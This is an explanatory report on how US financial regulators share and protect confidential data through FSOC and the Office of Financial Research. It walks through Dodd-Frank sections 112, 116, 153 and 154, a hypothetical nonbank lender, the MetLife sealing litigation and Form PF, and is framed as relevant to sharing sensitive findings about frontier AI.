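# Data sharing among US financial regulators through FSOC and the Office of Financial Research, and its bearing on sensitive findings about frontier AI

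## What FSOC and the Office of Financial Research are

The Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC, or the Council) is a committee of US financial regulators chaired by the Treasury Secretary. The Office of Financial Research (OFR, or the Office) is a Treasury office that collects and analyses data for the Council and its member agencies, the regulators and offices whose heads sit on the Council. Congress created both in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, after the financial crisis of 2007–09. One aim was to let regulators combine confidential information that each had held alone. Governments now face a comparable choice with frontier AI, the most capable AI systems. Officials who find something dangerous when testing a model or inspecting its developer must decide how many other public bodies to tell.

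### Supervision before 2008

US law divides financial supervision largely by type of institution. Before the crisis, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a Treasury bureau, supervised nationally chartered banks. The Federal Reserve supervised the holding companies that own banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insured deposits and supervised many state-chartered banks. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversaw securities firms, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) oversaw futures markets, and the states oversaw insurers. Each regulator gathered the data its own job required. Bank examiners wanted to know whether a bank could absorb losses on its loans, while SEC staff focused mostly on protecting investors.

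Lehman Brothers and American International Group (AIG) did business across these lines. Lehman, an investment bank, relied on short-term borrowing, much of it through repurchase agreements (repos), which are in effect loans secured by securities. The SEC supervised Lehman's parent company under a voluntary programme and could examine its books. But other regulators, some of them abroad, supervised Lehman's lenders and trading partners, and some of those firms were hardly regulated at all. No single agency could work out who would lose money if Lehman failed, or who would stop lending first.

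State commissioners supervised AIG's insurance subsidiaries. The Office of Thrift Supervision, a federal agency that the Dodd-Frank Act later abolished, supervised the parent company because AIG owned a savings bank. Much of the danger lay in a separate unit that sold credit default swaps, contracts that work like insurance against losses on debt. An examiner at a bank that had bought one of these contracts could see it and might reasonably count it as protection, but the bank's files didn't show what AIG had promised to everyone else. Suppose ten banks each hold $5 billion of protection from a seller that could pay out $10 billion in all. Each bank's records look sound, and only someone who adds up all ten contracts finds that the seller has promised $50 billion.

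This account of the crisis has wide support among officials. The Congressional Research Service's *Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2025) reports the view of observers, including regulators, that "gaps and silos" hampered the response to the build-up of risk. Brookings' *What is the Office of Financial Research?* says the Office was created because senior policymakers discovered in the middle of the crisis that they lacked data, particularly on firms outside the traditional banking system.

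This account is incomplete. The Congressional Research Service also points out that Lehman, AIG and the housing finance companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac did not face federal safety-and-soundness regulation comparable to that for banks. Better data might have shown officials a problem that they had little power to fix. Nobody can test how much gaps in data and gaps in authority each contributed to the crisis, but Congress addressed both by giving the new Council access to information and a way to bring large nonbank firms under stricter supervision.

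### The Council's members and votes

The Council has 15 members, of whom ten vote.

| Voting member | Main field |
|---|---|
| Treasury Secretary (chair) | Economic and financial policy |
| Chair of the Federal Reserve Board | Bank holding companies, some state banks, monetary policy |
| Comptroller of the Currency | National banks |
| Chair of the FDIC | Deposit insurance, many state banks |
| Chair of the National Credit Union Administration | Credit unions |
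| Chair of the SEC | Securities markets, investment funds |
| Chair of the CFTC | Futures and most swaps |
| Director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency | Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac, Federal Home Loan Banks |
| Director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | Consumer financial products |
| Independent member with insurance expertise | Insurance |

The insurance member is the only voting member who does not lead a department or agency. The states regulate insurance, so there was no federal insurance regulator to fill a seat. According to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *A Simple Fix to Maintain FSOC's Insurance Expertise*, policymakers still created a voting seat for insurance because of AIG's role in the financial crisis.

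The five nonvoting members are the directors of OFR and of the Federal Insurance Office (another Treasury unit), and one state regulator each for insurance, banking and securities. They advise the council and may normally attend all its proceedings. Under the U.S. Code's *Financial Stability Oversight Council established*, the one exception is that the chair may exclude them, after a vote of the member agencies, when necessary to protect the free exchange of confidential supervisory information. Congress evidently expected that regulators would sometimes speak more openly in a smaller group.

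Only members have a right to attend Council meetings. Agencies such as the SEC normally decide matters by a majority vote of their commissioners, but on the Council the agency's chair casts the vote alone, and the other commissioners need an invitation to attend. The Congressional Research Service notes that some SEC commissioners reportedly complained about this in 2014. The Council has also turned away a member of Congress who tried to attend a meeting.

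Not every seat has been occupied lately. Nine voting and four nonvoting members attended the September 29, 2026 meeting, according to *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026), a republished Treasury notice. Its attendance list includes neither an insurance member nor an OFR director. The U.S. Treasury's (2025) list for a March 2025 meeting included both posts, with an acting director representing the Office.

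Most decisions need a simple majority of the voting members then serving, but the Treasury Secretary has more influence than one vote in ten would suggest. The Secretary calls the meetings, in practice sets the agenda, and decides what to redact from the minutes. A majority of members can also call a meeting, and the Council must meet at least quarterly. Many important decisions require the Secretary's vote in favour, which amounts to a veto. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury can also use the Council, which is meant to coordinate independent regulators, to press its agenda on them.

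The Council has no power to regulate, so it cannot write rules for a market or order a bank to hold more capital. If its members identify a threat, they can recommend action to the agency with authority over it, or to Congress if no agency has authority. The agency may decline. In its first 15 years, the Council used its formal power to recommend new rules only once, for money market funds in 2012.

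The Council's strongest power is to place a nonbank financial company under Federal Reserve supervision. It does this by designating the company, which requires a determination that trouble there could threaten the financial system and a two-thirds vote that includes the chair. The Council designated four companies this way: AIG, GE Capital, Prudential and MetLife. By late 2018 all four designations had ended, after a court overturned MetLife's and the Council rescinded the others. The Council has separately designated eight payment, clearing and settlement systems, which remain under the supervision of the SEC, the CFTC or the Federal Reserve.

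Council members may recognise a danger when they combine their information, but someone with power over the firm has to act on it. A warning that stays within the Council accomplishes little, so the arrangement depends on information getting back to agencies and their staff.

### The Office of Financial Research

FSOC's members meet a few times a year and its secretariat is small, so it relies on OFR to assemble data sets. OFR is part of the Treasury, but Congress gave its director unusual freedom. Under the U.S. Code's *Office of Financial Research established*, the President appoints the director with the Senate's consent for a six-year term, which is longer than a presidential term. The director has "sole discretion" over how to carry out the Office's duties and may not lead a financial regulator at the same time. The director also testifies to Congress without clearing the testimony with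 anyone in the executive branch.

The office is less independent in practice. Its director must consult the Treasury Secretary on budget and staffing, and no statute protects the director from dismissal without cause. No director has served a full six-year term. The last confirmed director, Dino Falaschetti, left in 2022, and the post still had no permanent holder by November 2025.

The Treasury funds OFR by charging assessments to bank holding companies with at least $250 billion in assets, bank holding companies that regulators class as globally systemically important, and nonbank companies under Federal Reserve supervision. Since the last nonbank designation ended in 2018, only large banks have paid. The money goes into a separate Financial Research Fund, and OFR can keep what it does not spend for later years. The U.S. Treasury's *FSOC Budget Information for Fiscal Year 2026* explains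 that the assessments also cover the Council's expenses.

Neither body therefore has to ask Congress for money each year. Supporters can argue that this insulates a research office that may have to deliver unwelcome news. Critics in Congress object that OFR's fees escape proper oversight and that its work duplicates what others do. One of them, Senator Ted Cruz, has repeatedly introduced bills to abolish the office.

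Congress required the Office to have two units, and the U.S. Code's *Organizational structure; responsibilities of primary programmatic units* sets out their jobs. The Data Center collects, checks and maintains data from member agencies, commercial vendors, public sources and, under its own powers, financial companies. It shares the data with the Council and member agencies as their regulatory work requires, and must not publish anything confidential. The Research and Analysis Center uses data to measure risk across the financial system. It also investigates market disruptions and evaluates stress tests, which estimate how financial firms would fare in a severe downturn. A Technology Center, added later, runs the computing. Deep cuts in 2025 and 2026 left the Office with a much smaller staff.

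The Office's work on repos is the best example of what it can add. Many repos pass through a clearing house, which stands between borrower and lender and keeps records of both. In the non-centrally cleared bilateral market, the two sides deal directly, and regulators had no comprehensive data on them. In its *Congressional Budget Justification and Annual Performance Plan and Report FY 2027*, OFR reports that its new collection let regulators see more than $5 trillion of these loans, on top of about $7 trillion they could already observe. By that count, regulators had been unable to see roughly two-fifths of the market. This large gain in visibility came from collecting new data, and the Office does not claim that it has averted a crisis.

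### What is confidential, and who could be harmed

Confidential financial information takes several forms, and a leak would hurt different people in each case.

Supervisory findings are the conclusions that examiners reach about a bank. After an examination, supervisors rate the bank from 1 (strongest) to 5 (weakest) under the Uniform Financial Institutions Rating System. They share the rating with the bank but not with the public. The rating is confidential supervisory information, the regulators' term for non-public material that they produce or obtain in supervising a bank. A bank's fee invoice could reveal its rating, because under the OCC's *Notice of Fees Semiannual Assessment*, a bank with a rating of 3 pays a 50 percent surcharge on its supervisory fees.

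If a bank's poor rating leaked, depositors might withdraw their money and cause the bank to fail over a weakness it could have repaired. Its customers could lose access to credit, and depositors at similar banks might panic too. Leaks would also hurt the regulator, because bankers who expect them have reason to tell examiners less. Secrecy protects investors and large depositors from a panic, but it also keeps them from learning which banks are weak, which they have an obvious interest in knowing.

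Transaction and position data are records of what firms have traded and what they hold. The U.S. Code defines transaction data as a description of a financial contract detailed enough for an outsider to value it. Position data cover the assets and liabilities on a company's balance sheet, including who is on the other side of each contract. An example is the record of an overnight repo in which a dealer lends a hedge fund $500 million against Treasury bonds. If the record leaked, competitors who saw that the fund depended on such loans could sell the same bonds first and profit when the fund had to sell at a lower price. The fund's lenders might all withdraw at once, and a forced sale could push prices down for everyone who holds those bonds. The dealer's other clients would learn that their trades might not stay private.

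Because these records are commercially valuable, Congress generally barred OFR employees who have had access to them from working for or advising a financial company for a year afterwards. Pooling makes the records more sensitive, since one dealer's records reveal part of a fund's borrowing and the combined records of all its dealers may reveal nearly all of it.

Companies also hand over material about themselves, such as business plans, internal forecasts and evidence in their own defence. A company facing designation can present evidence at a hearing, and the Council gathers non-public information about its operations. Disclosing this material could reveal a company's plans to competitors and, if it suggested weakness at an insurer, lead policyholders to cash in their policies. For the same reason, the Council's early designation procedure kept the names of companies under review confidential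 until a final decision. When the Council released Prudential from designation in 2018, it published a 66-page explanation with heavy redactions. Prudential's total assets had grown since its designation, and the Congressional Research Service found the decision difficult to evaluate without the confidential record.

The Council's deliberations are sensitive even when they contain no company's data. On July 15, 2026, the members met in closed session and heard briefings on a geopolitical risk exercise, the Council's AI working group, and cybersecurity, among other subjects. The U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026) lists the topics and attendees but includes almost nothing about what any member argued. If a remark leaked that regulators had doubts about a particular lender, it could start the run they were trying to prevent, with losses for the lender and for investors in similar firms. Members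 who feared being quoted would also raise fewer tentative concerns, which may be the most useful ones in a body whose purpose is early warning. However, the secrecy makes it harder for the public to judge whether the Council is doing its job.

The example of the ten banks and their overstretched seller of protection shows why regulators pool such material despite these dangers. Nobody discovers that the seller has promised $50 billion until one recipient holds enough of the contracts to add them up, and it is hard to know beforehand which agency has the missing record or the expertise to understand it. Yet each agency that receives the combined file adds employees, contractors and computer systems through which it could leak. If ten recipients each had a 1 percent chance of leaking the file in a given year, independently of one another, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰,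 or about 9.6 percent. These figures are invented, and real agencies differ widely in how well they protect data, but each added recipient raises the risk. An agency that holds a missing record, notices a danger the others missed, or has the power to act may justify sharing the file, while an agency that does none of these adds little except risk.

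## How the Dodd-Frank Act lets agencies pool data

The Council and OFR can ask other agencies for data and compel financial companies to supply it. The Dodd-Frank Act sets out these powers mainly in sections 112, 116, 153 and 154. The table lists them in rough order of use.

| Power | Section | Must the recipient comply? |
|---|---|---|
| The Council asks member agencies for data | 112 | No |
| OFR requires reports from a financial company | 112 and 154 | Yes |
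| OFR subpoenas a financial company | 153 | Yes, and a court can enforce it |
| The Council asks the Federal Reserve to examine a nonbank | 112 | No, the Federal Reserve may decline |
| OFR requires certified reports from the largest bank holding companies and designated nonbanks | 116 | Yes |
| OFR sets a standard data format | 153 | Yes, but agencies have three years |

Alder Credit, an invented nonbank lender, has lent $200 billion to businesses. It raises part of the money by selling short-term notes, and must sell new ones as the old ones fall due. It can also borrow $2 billion on demand from each of 20 banks through credit lines it has not yet used. Some Council members worry that investors may stop buying the notes. Alder would then have to repay the outstanding notes from its cash and credit lines, and could default if those ran out.

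The closest real case is GE Capital, the only nonbank lender that the Council has designated. It sold $272 billion of assets and cut its short-term funding by 86 percent before the Council lifted the designation in 2016, according to the Congressional Research Service.

### Asking other agencies first

The Council would start with its own members. Section 112, which FindLaw reproduces in full, lets it ask member agencies, OFR and the Federal Insurance Office for any data it needs to monitor markets for risks or carry out its other duties. It does not have to show first that Alder is dangerous.

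In this case the Council would ask the bank regulators about Alder's credit lines and the SEC how many of the notes belong to money market funds, which invest in short-term debt. Suppose the replies show $40 billion of unused credit lines and $30 billion of notes that fall due within a month. Alder's published accounts show another $5 billion in cash. On these figures, Alder has $45 billion to repay $30 billion, so it looks safe.

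Section 112 authorises agencies to submit information to the Council "notwithstanding any other provision of law". A bank regulator could therefore send the Council records that another statute allowed it to use only for supervising banks. Without the "notwithstanding" phrase, agency lawyers would have to check each data set against the law under which the agency collected it, and any doubt would give the agency a reason to refuse.

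The override covers submissions to the Council, so it does not by itself allow the SEC to send a file straight to the OCC. It also omits state regulators, which the act lists separately from member agencies, although the Council must also collect information from them. And it may not let an agency share data it has bought, because a contract that restricts sharing is arguably not a "provision of law". Feldberg (2020), a former OFR official, notes in *Fixing financial data to assess systemic risk* that a regulator may pay for private data it cannot share with regulators who have not subscribed.

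A more basic limit is that section 112 permits agencies to share data but does not require them to. If the SEC declined to send its records on Alder's notes, the Council could not penalise it. OFR could not subpoena the SEC either, because it can subpoena only financial companies.

Congress appears to have deliberately "authorized" agencies to share data with the Council rather than requiring them to. It wrote plainer orders elsewhere in the act. Under section 116, for example, large bank holding companies "shall provide" copies of certain reports when the Council asks. Leaving the choice to agencies also fits the Council's role, since it coordinates regulators and generally cannot overrule them. An implied duty to share could be argued from the same section that authorizes sharing, because it also states that the Council "shall" collect information from member agencies, which would be hard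 if they could all refuse. But the Council's duty to collect information does not by itself oblige agencies to provide it.

Leaving the decision to the agency has some merit, because its staff know why a record is sensitive and can suggest a narrower request or offer a summary. But it causes delay, and the agency sometimes refuses. OFR obtained large banks' stress-test data from the Federal Reserve, but Feldberg reports that this took several years of negotiation and a public request for comment. A delay that long would be no use in Alder's case, because its notes fall due in a month.

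If an agency is reluctant to share data on the largest banks, the Council can get some of it from the banks themselves. Under section 116, as set out in the U.S. Code, it can demand copies of reports that a bank holding company has had to file with other regulators. The Council could therefore go directly to Alder's biggest bank lenders for filings that covered their credit lines. Those filings would not include examiners' conclusions about the banks.

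### When OFR can go to the company

The agencies' files don't include notes held by foreign investors and others who do not report to a US regulator. Only Alder knows the full amount, and OFR can require Alder to report it under either of two provisions. Section 112 lets the Council, acting through OFR, demand reports from any nonbank financial company or bank holding company to assess whether the company threatens financial stability. Section 154 also lets OFR's director require a report after consulting the Council.

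Before OFR demands anything from a company that another agency regulates, both provisions require it to coordinate with that agency and, "whenever possible", to rely on information the agency already has. If Alder were foreign, section 112 would also require consultation with its home regulator where appropriate. These rules save companies from reporting the same facts twice. They also give a company or its regulator grounds to object. If the SEC already had monthly figures and OFR wanted daily ones, the SEC could reply that monthly figures were good enough. The act doesn't define "possible" or give the regulator a veto.

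OFR has a good case for asking Alder about the missing notes, because no agency has a record of them. Alder reports that another $20 billion of notes falls due within the month, which brings its total repayments to $50 billion. It has $45 billion of cash and credit lines, so it could run $5 billion short. The regulators could not have found this shortfall even by combining their records.

If no agency regulated Alder, OFR would have nobody to coordinate with and could approach the company sooner, though it would start with less information. The act thus makes lightly regulated companies easier to approach, which is sensible because regulators know the least about them.

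The Council's guidance on designating companies adds further steps. Under a new version proposed in March 2026 (Federal Register, 2026), the Council would first work with the responsible regulators to address risky activities across the financial system. It could notify an agency of a risk in writing and ask what the agency planned to do. It would consider designating an individual company only if this approach failed to address the risk.

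A review of Alder would then have two stages. In Stage 1, the Council would use public information, regulators' data and any information Alder volunteered. The Council would notify Alder at least 60 days before voting on whether to move to Stage 2. It would notify any regulator of the company no later than it notified Alder, and would share its early concerns so that the regulator could supply relevant data or deal with the problem. The Council would collect information directly from Alder only in Stage 2, generally through OFR.

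The proposal was still not final on July 15, 2026, according to the U.S. Treasury. The Treasury's notice of the September meeting, republished as *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience*, mentions no vote on it. FSOC's *Guidance on Nonbank Financial Company Determinations* (2023), which the proposal would replace, also has two stages but does not require the Council to try an activities-based approach first.

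Advance notice gives a company time to correct mistakes and reduce its risks, which might help it avoid designation. But the 60-day wait is twice as long as Alder has to repay its notes. The two-stage process suits a danger that builds up over years better than one that could cause a default next month. The wait is the Council's own policy, however. Section 112 has no waiting period, and it allows OFR to require reports for assessing a threat even if the Council has not begun a designation review.

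### The subpoena

Suppose Alder reports the total but refuses to name the investors who hold its notes. The Council wants the names because investors who also face losses elsewhere may be the first to stop buying. OFR can now use its subpoena power under section 153, which the U.S. Code limits in several ways. The director must first make two findings in writing:

- OFR requires the data to carry out its functions.
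- OFR has coordinated with the company's primary financial regulator, as section 154 requires.

The director must also sign the subpoena. If Alder still refused, a federal district court could order it to comply and punish continued refusal as contempt. OFR must involve the regulator in the process but doesn't need its agreement to issue the subpoena.

OFR did not use its subpoena power in its first ten years. Washington Monthly's *The Most Important Agency You've Never Heard Of* (2016) described the power as unused, for unclear reasons, and Feldberg wrote in December 2020 that OFR had still not subpoenaed a financial company. It is unclear whether OFR has issued a subpoena since then. The director's post was vacant in December 2025, and FSOC's minutes from that month (FSOC, 2025) list an official "performing the duties of the Director". A company resisting a subpoena might ask a court whether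 that official's signature was sufficient.

OFR's subpoena power may be useful even if it goes unused, because companies may cooperate when they know that OFR could compel them. In 2015, nine bank holding companies and seven securities lending agents volunteered data for two pilot projects. But the record up to 2020 suggests more that OFR was reluctant to use the power. Feldberg describes important data gaps that OFR had identified years earlier and had not filled. He argues that OFR should be willing to use its powers as a last resort, though he would prefer regulators to cooperate well enough that it never had to.

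### When the Federal Reserve can examine the company

Alder's managers now tell the Council that they could cover the $5 billion shortfall by selling some of the company's loans. Whether they could depends on how good the loans are and how quickly they would sell. Reports might not settle this, but examiners who could read the loan files and question staff might do better.

Section 112 lets the Council ask the Federal Reserve to examine Alder, but only after the data and reports it has obtained, discussions with management, and public information have left it unable to decide whether the company's activities threaten financial stability. The sole purpose of the examination is to determine whether the Federal Reserve should supervise Alder, so examiners could not use it as a general inspection of, for example, how the company treats its borrowers.

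The power applies to US nonbank companies, including those with foreign owners, under the Council's rule in the eCFR, the online code of federal regulations. Here too, Congress allowed action but did not require it. The Council "may request" an examination and the Federal Reserve "is authorized" to carry one out, so the Federal Reserve could decline.

If the examination confirmed the Council's concerns, members could vote to propose designating Alder. With all ten voting seats filled, the proposed designation would need seven votes, and so would the final decision after any hearing. Under the 2026 proposal, the Council would also have to find that the expected benefits of designation justified its costs.

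Designation would give the government steadier access to information. The Federal Reserve could examine Alder as its supervisor, although the U.S. Code requires it to rely as far as possible on other regulators' examinations of the company's subsidiaries. The Council could use section 116 to require certified reports on four subjects:

- Alder's financial condition
- its systems for monitoring and controlling risk
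- its dealings with any bank that it owns
- its potential to disrupt financial markets in bad conditions.

Section 116 applies automatically to bank holding companies with at least $250 billion in assets. The threshold was $50 billion until Congress raised it in 2018. The section covers a nonbank only after FSOC designates it, and no nonbanks are currently designated.

There is little recent evidence of how well this sequence works. The federal inspectors general who oversee most of the member agencies reviewed designations from December 2019 to July 2024. CIGFO's *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council’s Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026) found that the Council's designations committee never met in that time, although its charter called for quarterly meetings. Officials said nobody had identified a company to consider. The inspectors general accepted this because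 other committees that watch for risks were meeting regularly, and they suggested changing the charter. The Congressional Research Service finds no public record that the Council has begun reviewing any company for designation since 2014.

### Regular data and common formats

In Alder's case, the Council already had a company in mind. Section 154 also gives OFR a standing duty to collect transaction and position data from financial companies, whether or not anyone suspects them. If OFR had regularly collected data on short-term notes, it might have noticed the $20 billion gap months before it became urgent. Here the act uses "shall", but it lets the director set the schedule in consultation with the Council. The duty is hard to enforce because the act sets no deadline for carrying it out.

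If one bank reports a loan to "Alder Credit LLC" and another reports a loan to "Alder Holdings", OFR's analysts have to work out whether these are the same borrower before they can combine the data. A legal entity identifier, a standard code for one legal entity, would show whether they are. OFR can issue rules to standardise the types and formats of data that agencies collect on the Council's behalf, and section 153 requires member agencies to implement those rules.

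If an agency has not implemented an OFR data standard within three years of the final rule's publication, OFR may apply the rule itself to the companies that agency regulates, after consulting the Treasury Secretary. For example, if OFR published a rule on January 1, 2027 requiring lenders to use legal entity identifiers, an agency that did nothing could delay it until January 2030, when OFR could apply it directly. Even then, the agency would keep its separate legal power to collect data for its own purposes in any format it chose. A company might therefore have to report in two formats, a burden that standards are supposed to remove.

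According to Feldberg, by December 2020 OFR had tried to set a standard by regulation only in its rule on repo data. He proposes the legal entity identifier as a test case. The CFTC already required it in derivatives markets, but other agencies were reluctant to adopt it because they had their own codes. Three years is a long time to adopt an identifier that already exists, but some delay is reasonable because agencies and companies would have to change many old systems.

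### Giving the combined data back to agencies

OFR now has a file on Alder that no other agency could have put together. Section 153 allows OFR to share data with the Council and member agencies, and Section 154 requires its Data Center to make its data available to them "as necessary to support their regulatory responsibilities". Separate limits apply to what recipients may do with the data.

Member agencies may choose whether to submit data to the Council, but OFR must supply them with the data they need. An agency could therefore withhold its own records and still benefit from other agencies' data. Making access depend on contribution would give agencies a reason to share, but it could also keep a warning from the only regulator able to act on it.

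The words "as necessary" also limit sharing. The OCC supervises some of the banks that have promised to lend to Alder, so it clearly needs to know that the company may soon draw on all its credit lines at once. The SEC has a similar need because money market funds hold $30 billion of the notes. The National Credit Union Administration would have a much weaker claim if no credit union had dealings with Alder. The act does not specify who decides what is necessary when OFR and an agency disagree.

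An agency may need only part of the file. The SEC could warn money market funds' supervisors about the $5 billion shortfall without knowing how much each bank had promised to lend. The OCC might need the figures for the banks it supervises, plus one total for the rest. Sending each agency only what it needs would meet the duty in section 154 and leave fewer copies of the full file to protect.

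## Legal limits on disclosing and passing on shared data

Several agencies now hold parts of the file on Alder. A congressional committee, a foreign central bank, a newspaper or one of Alder's competitors might want to see it. Their access depends partly on how the data reached the government, because Congress wrote different confidentiality clauses for different kinds of data.

Sections 112 and 153 of the Dodd-Frank Act cover most of the information the Council and OFR handle. A separate clause in Title VIII covers payment and clearing systems, and Section 404 covers Form PF, the confidential report that advisers to hedge funds and other private funds file with the SEC.

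### The general duty of confidentiality

Under section 112(d)(5), the Council, OFR and the member agencies "shall maintain the confidentiality" of any data, information and reports submitted to them under this part of the act. The duty is broad, but the text, which FindLaw reproduces, doesn't define confidentiality or mention onward sharing, Congress or the courts. If the Federal Reserve showed the Alder file to the Bank of England under a promise of secrecy, lawyers could disagree about whether it had breached the duty or kept the file confidential.

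MetLife's lawsuit against the Council tested how far the duty reaches. The insurer had voluntarily given the Council more than 21,000 pages while the Council was considering whether to designate it. When MetLife sued to overturn the designation, both sides filed much of the record under seal. Better Markets, a nonprofit focused on the financial system, asked the trial court to unseal it. The judge refused, reasoning that section 112 decided the question.

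The appeals court disagreed. In *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council*, Chief Judge Garland (2017) found that nothing in the act displaces the public's long-standing right to see court records. Judges weigh that right against other interests using six factors, including the need for public access and the possible harm to those who object to disclosure. Section 112 therefore binds the Council and the agencies, but it does not automatically keep their documents secret once they are filed in court.

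In *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2018), the trial judge at the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia then applied the six factors and again refused to unseal anything. She gave heavy weight to the duty in section 112, as the appeals court had directed. MetLife's information stayed confidential only because the judge weighed the interests and decided in its favor. About 2,300 pages, a little over half of the record, remained wholly sealed.

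The sealed pages included 32 highly sensitive documents from state insurance regulators. The states had given them to the Council voluntarily, under memorandums of understanding (MOUs), which are written agreements on how agencies will treat shared information. The judge doubted that any state had meant its documents to end up in court. But MetLife had a right to challenge the full record the Council had considered, and the states could not limit that right. So an agency that gives the Council a document can lose control of it if the Council relies on it and the company sues.

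The case also shows how combining documents can make public facts sensitive. The public already knew that General Electric had sold part of its business because of designation. MetLife had mentioned those sales to the Council while arguing that designation could break up its own business in the same way. Anyone who found General Electric's name in the file could have guessed that MetLife might sell businesses, which would have weakened its position with buyers. Officials therefore cannot safely release a combined file just because each fact is already public.

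Section 112 also protects legal privilege, the right to keep certain documents out of legal proceedings. Someone who shows a privileged document to an outsider can lose that right. Suppose Alder gives OFR a memo from its lawyers on whether banks could cancel its credit lines. Doing so does not waive the privilege, so investors suing Alder could not demand the memo merely because OFR had read it. The same rule protects a bank regulator that submits privileged examination material. Without this protection, lawyers would have reason to hold back the most candid documents.

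The rule only preserves a privilege that already exists, and it does not prevent leaks. It also refers to the "submission" of data, which clearly describes most sharing with the Council or OFR. It is less clear that OFR makes a "submission" when it forwards the memo to the SEC.

Finally, the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request records from federal agencies, applies to the submitted data, "including the exceptions thereunder". The Council can therefore refuse a request for the Alder file only if one of those exceptions covers it, and having received the file under section 112 is not enough by itself.

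### Data that OFR passes to other agencies

Section 153(b) adds stricter conditions for data that OFR shares with the Council, member agencies or the Bureau of Economic Analysis, a federal statistical agency. Under the U.S. Code's *Purpose and duties of the Office*, recipients must keep the data at least as securely as OFR does. They may not share it with "any individual or entity" without the Council's permission.

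The security condition requires OFR data to be protected at least as well as OFR protects it. If OFR tightened its controls, the SEC would have to do the same for any OFR data it held, but the SEC could also lawfully match weak controls. The clause doesn't make anyone responsible for checking. OFR's director must separately protect the data that the Data Center keeps, but this duty does not clearly extend to copies at other agencies.

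The limit on onward sharing is strict. The OCC would need the Council's permission to send OFR's file to a state banking commissioner whose banks had lent to Alder. Read literally, the act would require permission even for the OCC to send the file to another member agency, although OFR could share it with that agency directly. The act sets no deadline or standard for the Council's decision.

The originating agency, which first obtained the information, has no special power over its release. If the Council decided by its usual majority with all ten voting seats filled, six members could release data the SEC had supplied, over the SEC's objection. A state insurance commissioner who had supplied data would have no vote, because the state members are nonvoting. This is a weakness, since the originating agency often knows best why a record is dangerous. But a veto would let one agency block a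 warning that others needed, perhaps to hide its own mistakes.

Section 153(b) applies only to data that OFR shares. If the SEC sent the Council its own figures on Alder's notes, the general duty in section 112 and a 2011 agreement among the members would apply instead.

OFR must also provide "certain data" to financial firms and the public, to make markets more transparent and support research. It must first consult member agencies, which can object but cannot block the release. It must also protect intellectual property and confidential business information.

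### Payment and clearing systems

Title VIII covers the systems through which financial firms pay one another and settle trades. Its clause on confidential information, in the U.S. Code, names the bodies that may receive it. The Council, the Federal Reserve and the responsible regulators can share with one another and with:

- the Treasury Secretary and the Federal Reserve Banks
- state supervisors of financial institutions
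- foreign financial supervisors, central banks and finance ministries.

The agency that shares the information must get "reasonable assurances of confidentiality" and can set other terms. A recipient may not pass the information to anyone outside the list "without complying with applicable law". This is weaker than a ban, because other statutes determine whether the recipient may pass it on. The only statute cited in the provision is a section of commodities law that limits what the CFTC may disclose.

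Suppose the SEC gives the Federal Reserve an examination report on a clearing house, and the Federal Reserve wants to send it to the Bank of England. Both recipients are on the list, so the clause does not require the SEC's consent. The SEC would best protect itself by requiring, when it first shared the report, that the Federal Reserve get its consent before passing it on.

Agencies also have less power to withhold information under Title VIII. According to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack, the Council and the Federal Reserve must first ask the supervising agency whether it can supply what they need. If it has not supplied everything in less than 15 days, they may go directly to the payment or clearing system. Agencies may also "promptly notify each other of material concerns", so they can give a warning before they share the full file.

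The public cannot use the Freedom of Information Act to get information obtained under the section or the agencies' own assessments of which systems matter most, because Congress exempted both.

### Private funds and Form PF

Form PF shows a fund's borrowing, trading positions and counterparties (the firms on the other side of its trades). The U.S. Code's *Reports by investment advisers* provides that the SEC "shall make available" to the Council whatever reports the Council considers necessary to assess a private fund's systemic risk. The SEC can decline to submit data under section 112, but it cannot withhold these Form PF reports.

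The Council must keep the reports as confidential as the law requires the SEC to. That standard is high, because nobody can compel the SEC to disclose them outside a few exceptions:

- The SEC may not use the clause to withhold the reports from Congress, "upon an agreement of confidentiality".
- It may comply with requests from other federal agencies acting within their jurisdiction, and from self-regulatory organisations, which are industry bodies that police their own members.
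- It may comply with a federal court order in a case that the United States or the SEC has brought.

The court exception is narrow. It would not cover a case like MetLife's, which the company brought itself. An investor suing a hedge fund could not use it to get the fund's Form PF from the SEC.

Other agencies and self-regulatory organisations that receive the reports must protect them to the same level. All recipients, including the Council, are exempt from the Freedom of Information Act for these reports. The SEC must also treat proprietary information, such as trading strategies and research methods, like facts learned in an examination. The U.S. Code bars SEC staff from disclosing such facts outside the agency without the SEC's approval, except in public hearings or in response to requests from either House of Congress.

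The Form PF clause doesn't specify who decides whether the Council may pass the reports on. If the Council received a report directly from the SEC and wanted to show it to a state insurance regulator, it would have to decide whether doing so met the SEC's standard. If OFR shared the report, section 153(b) would also require the recipient to get the Council's permission before passing it on.

| Clause | Can the originating agency refuse to share at first? | Who decides on onward sharing? | Can the originating agency veto it? | Does the Freedom of Information Act apply? |
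|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 112(d)(5) | Yes | Not stated | Not stated | Yes, with its exceptions |
| Section 153(b) | Yes | The Council | No | Yes, with its exceptions |
| Title VIII | Yes, but after 15 days the Council or Federal Reserve can go to the company | The holder, within the list; other laws apply outside it | Only through terms it set when sharing | No |
| Form PF | No, the SEC must give the Council what it needs | The SEC for its own copies; not stated for the Council's | Not stated for the Council's copies | No |

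### Penalties and departing staff

None of the four clauses sets a penalty for a breach or requires recipients to cover legal costs, which was once a condition of access to swap data. An agency can discipline an employee who leaks, and other agencies can stop sharing data with that agency, but prosecution depends on general criminal law.

The Trade Secrets Act forbids federal employees to disclose confidential business information without legal authority. Offenders face up to a year in prison and lose their jobs. Prosecutors might also use section 641 of the federal criminal code, which covers theft and misuse of government property. The OCC warns in its current rules that unauthorised disclosure of its information could be punished under section 641.

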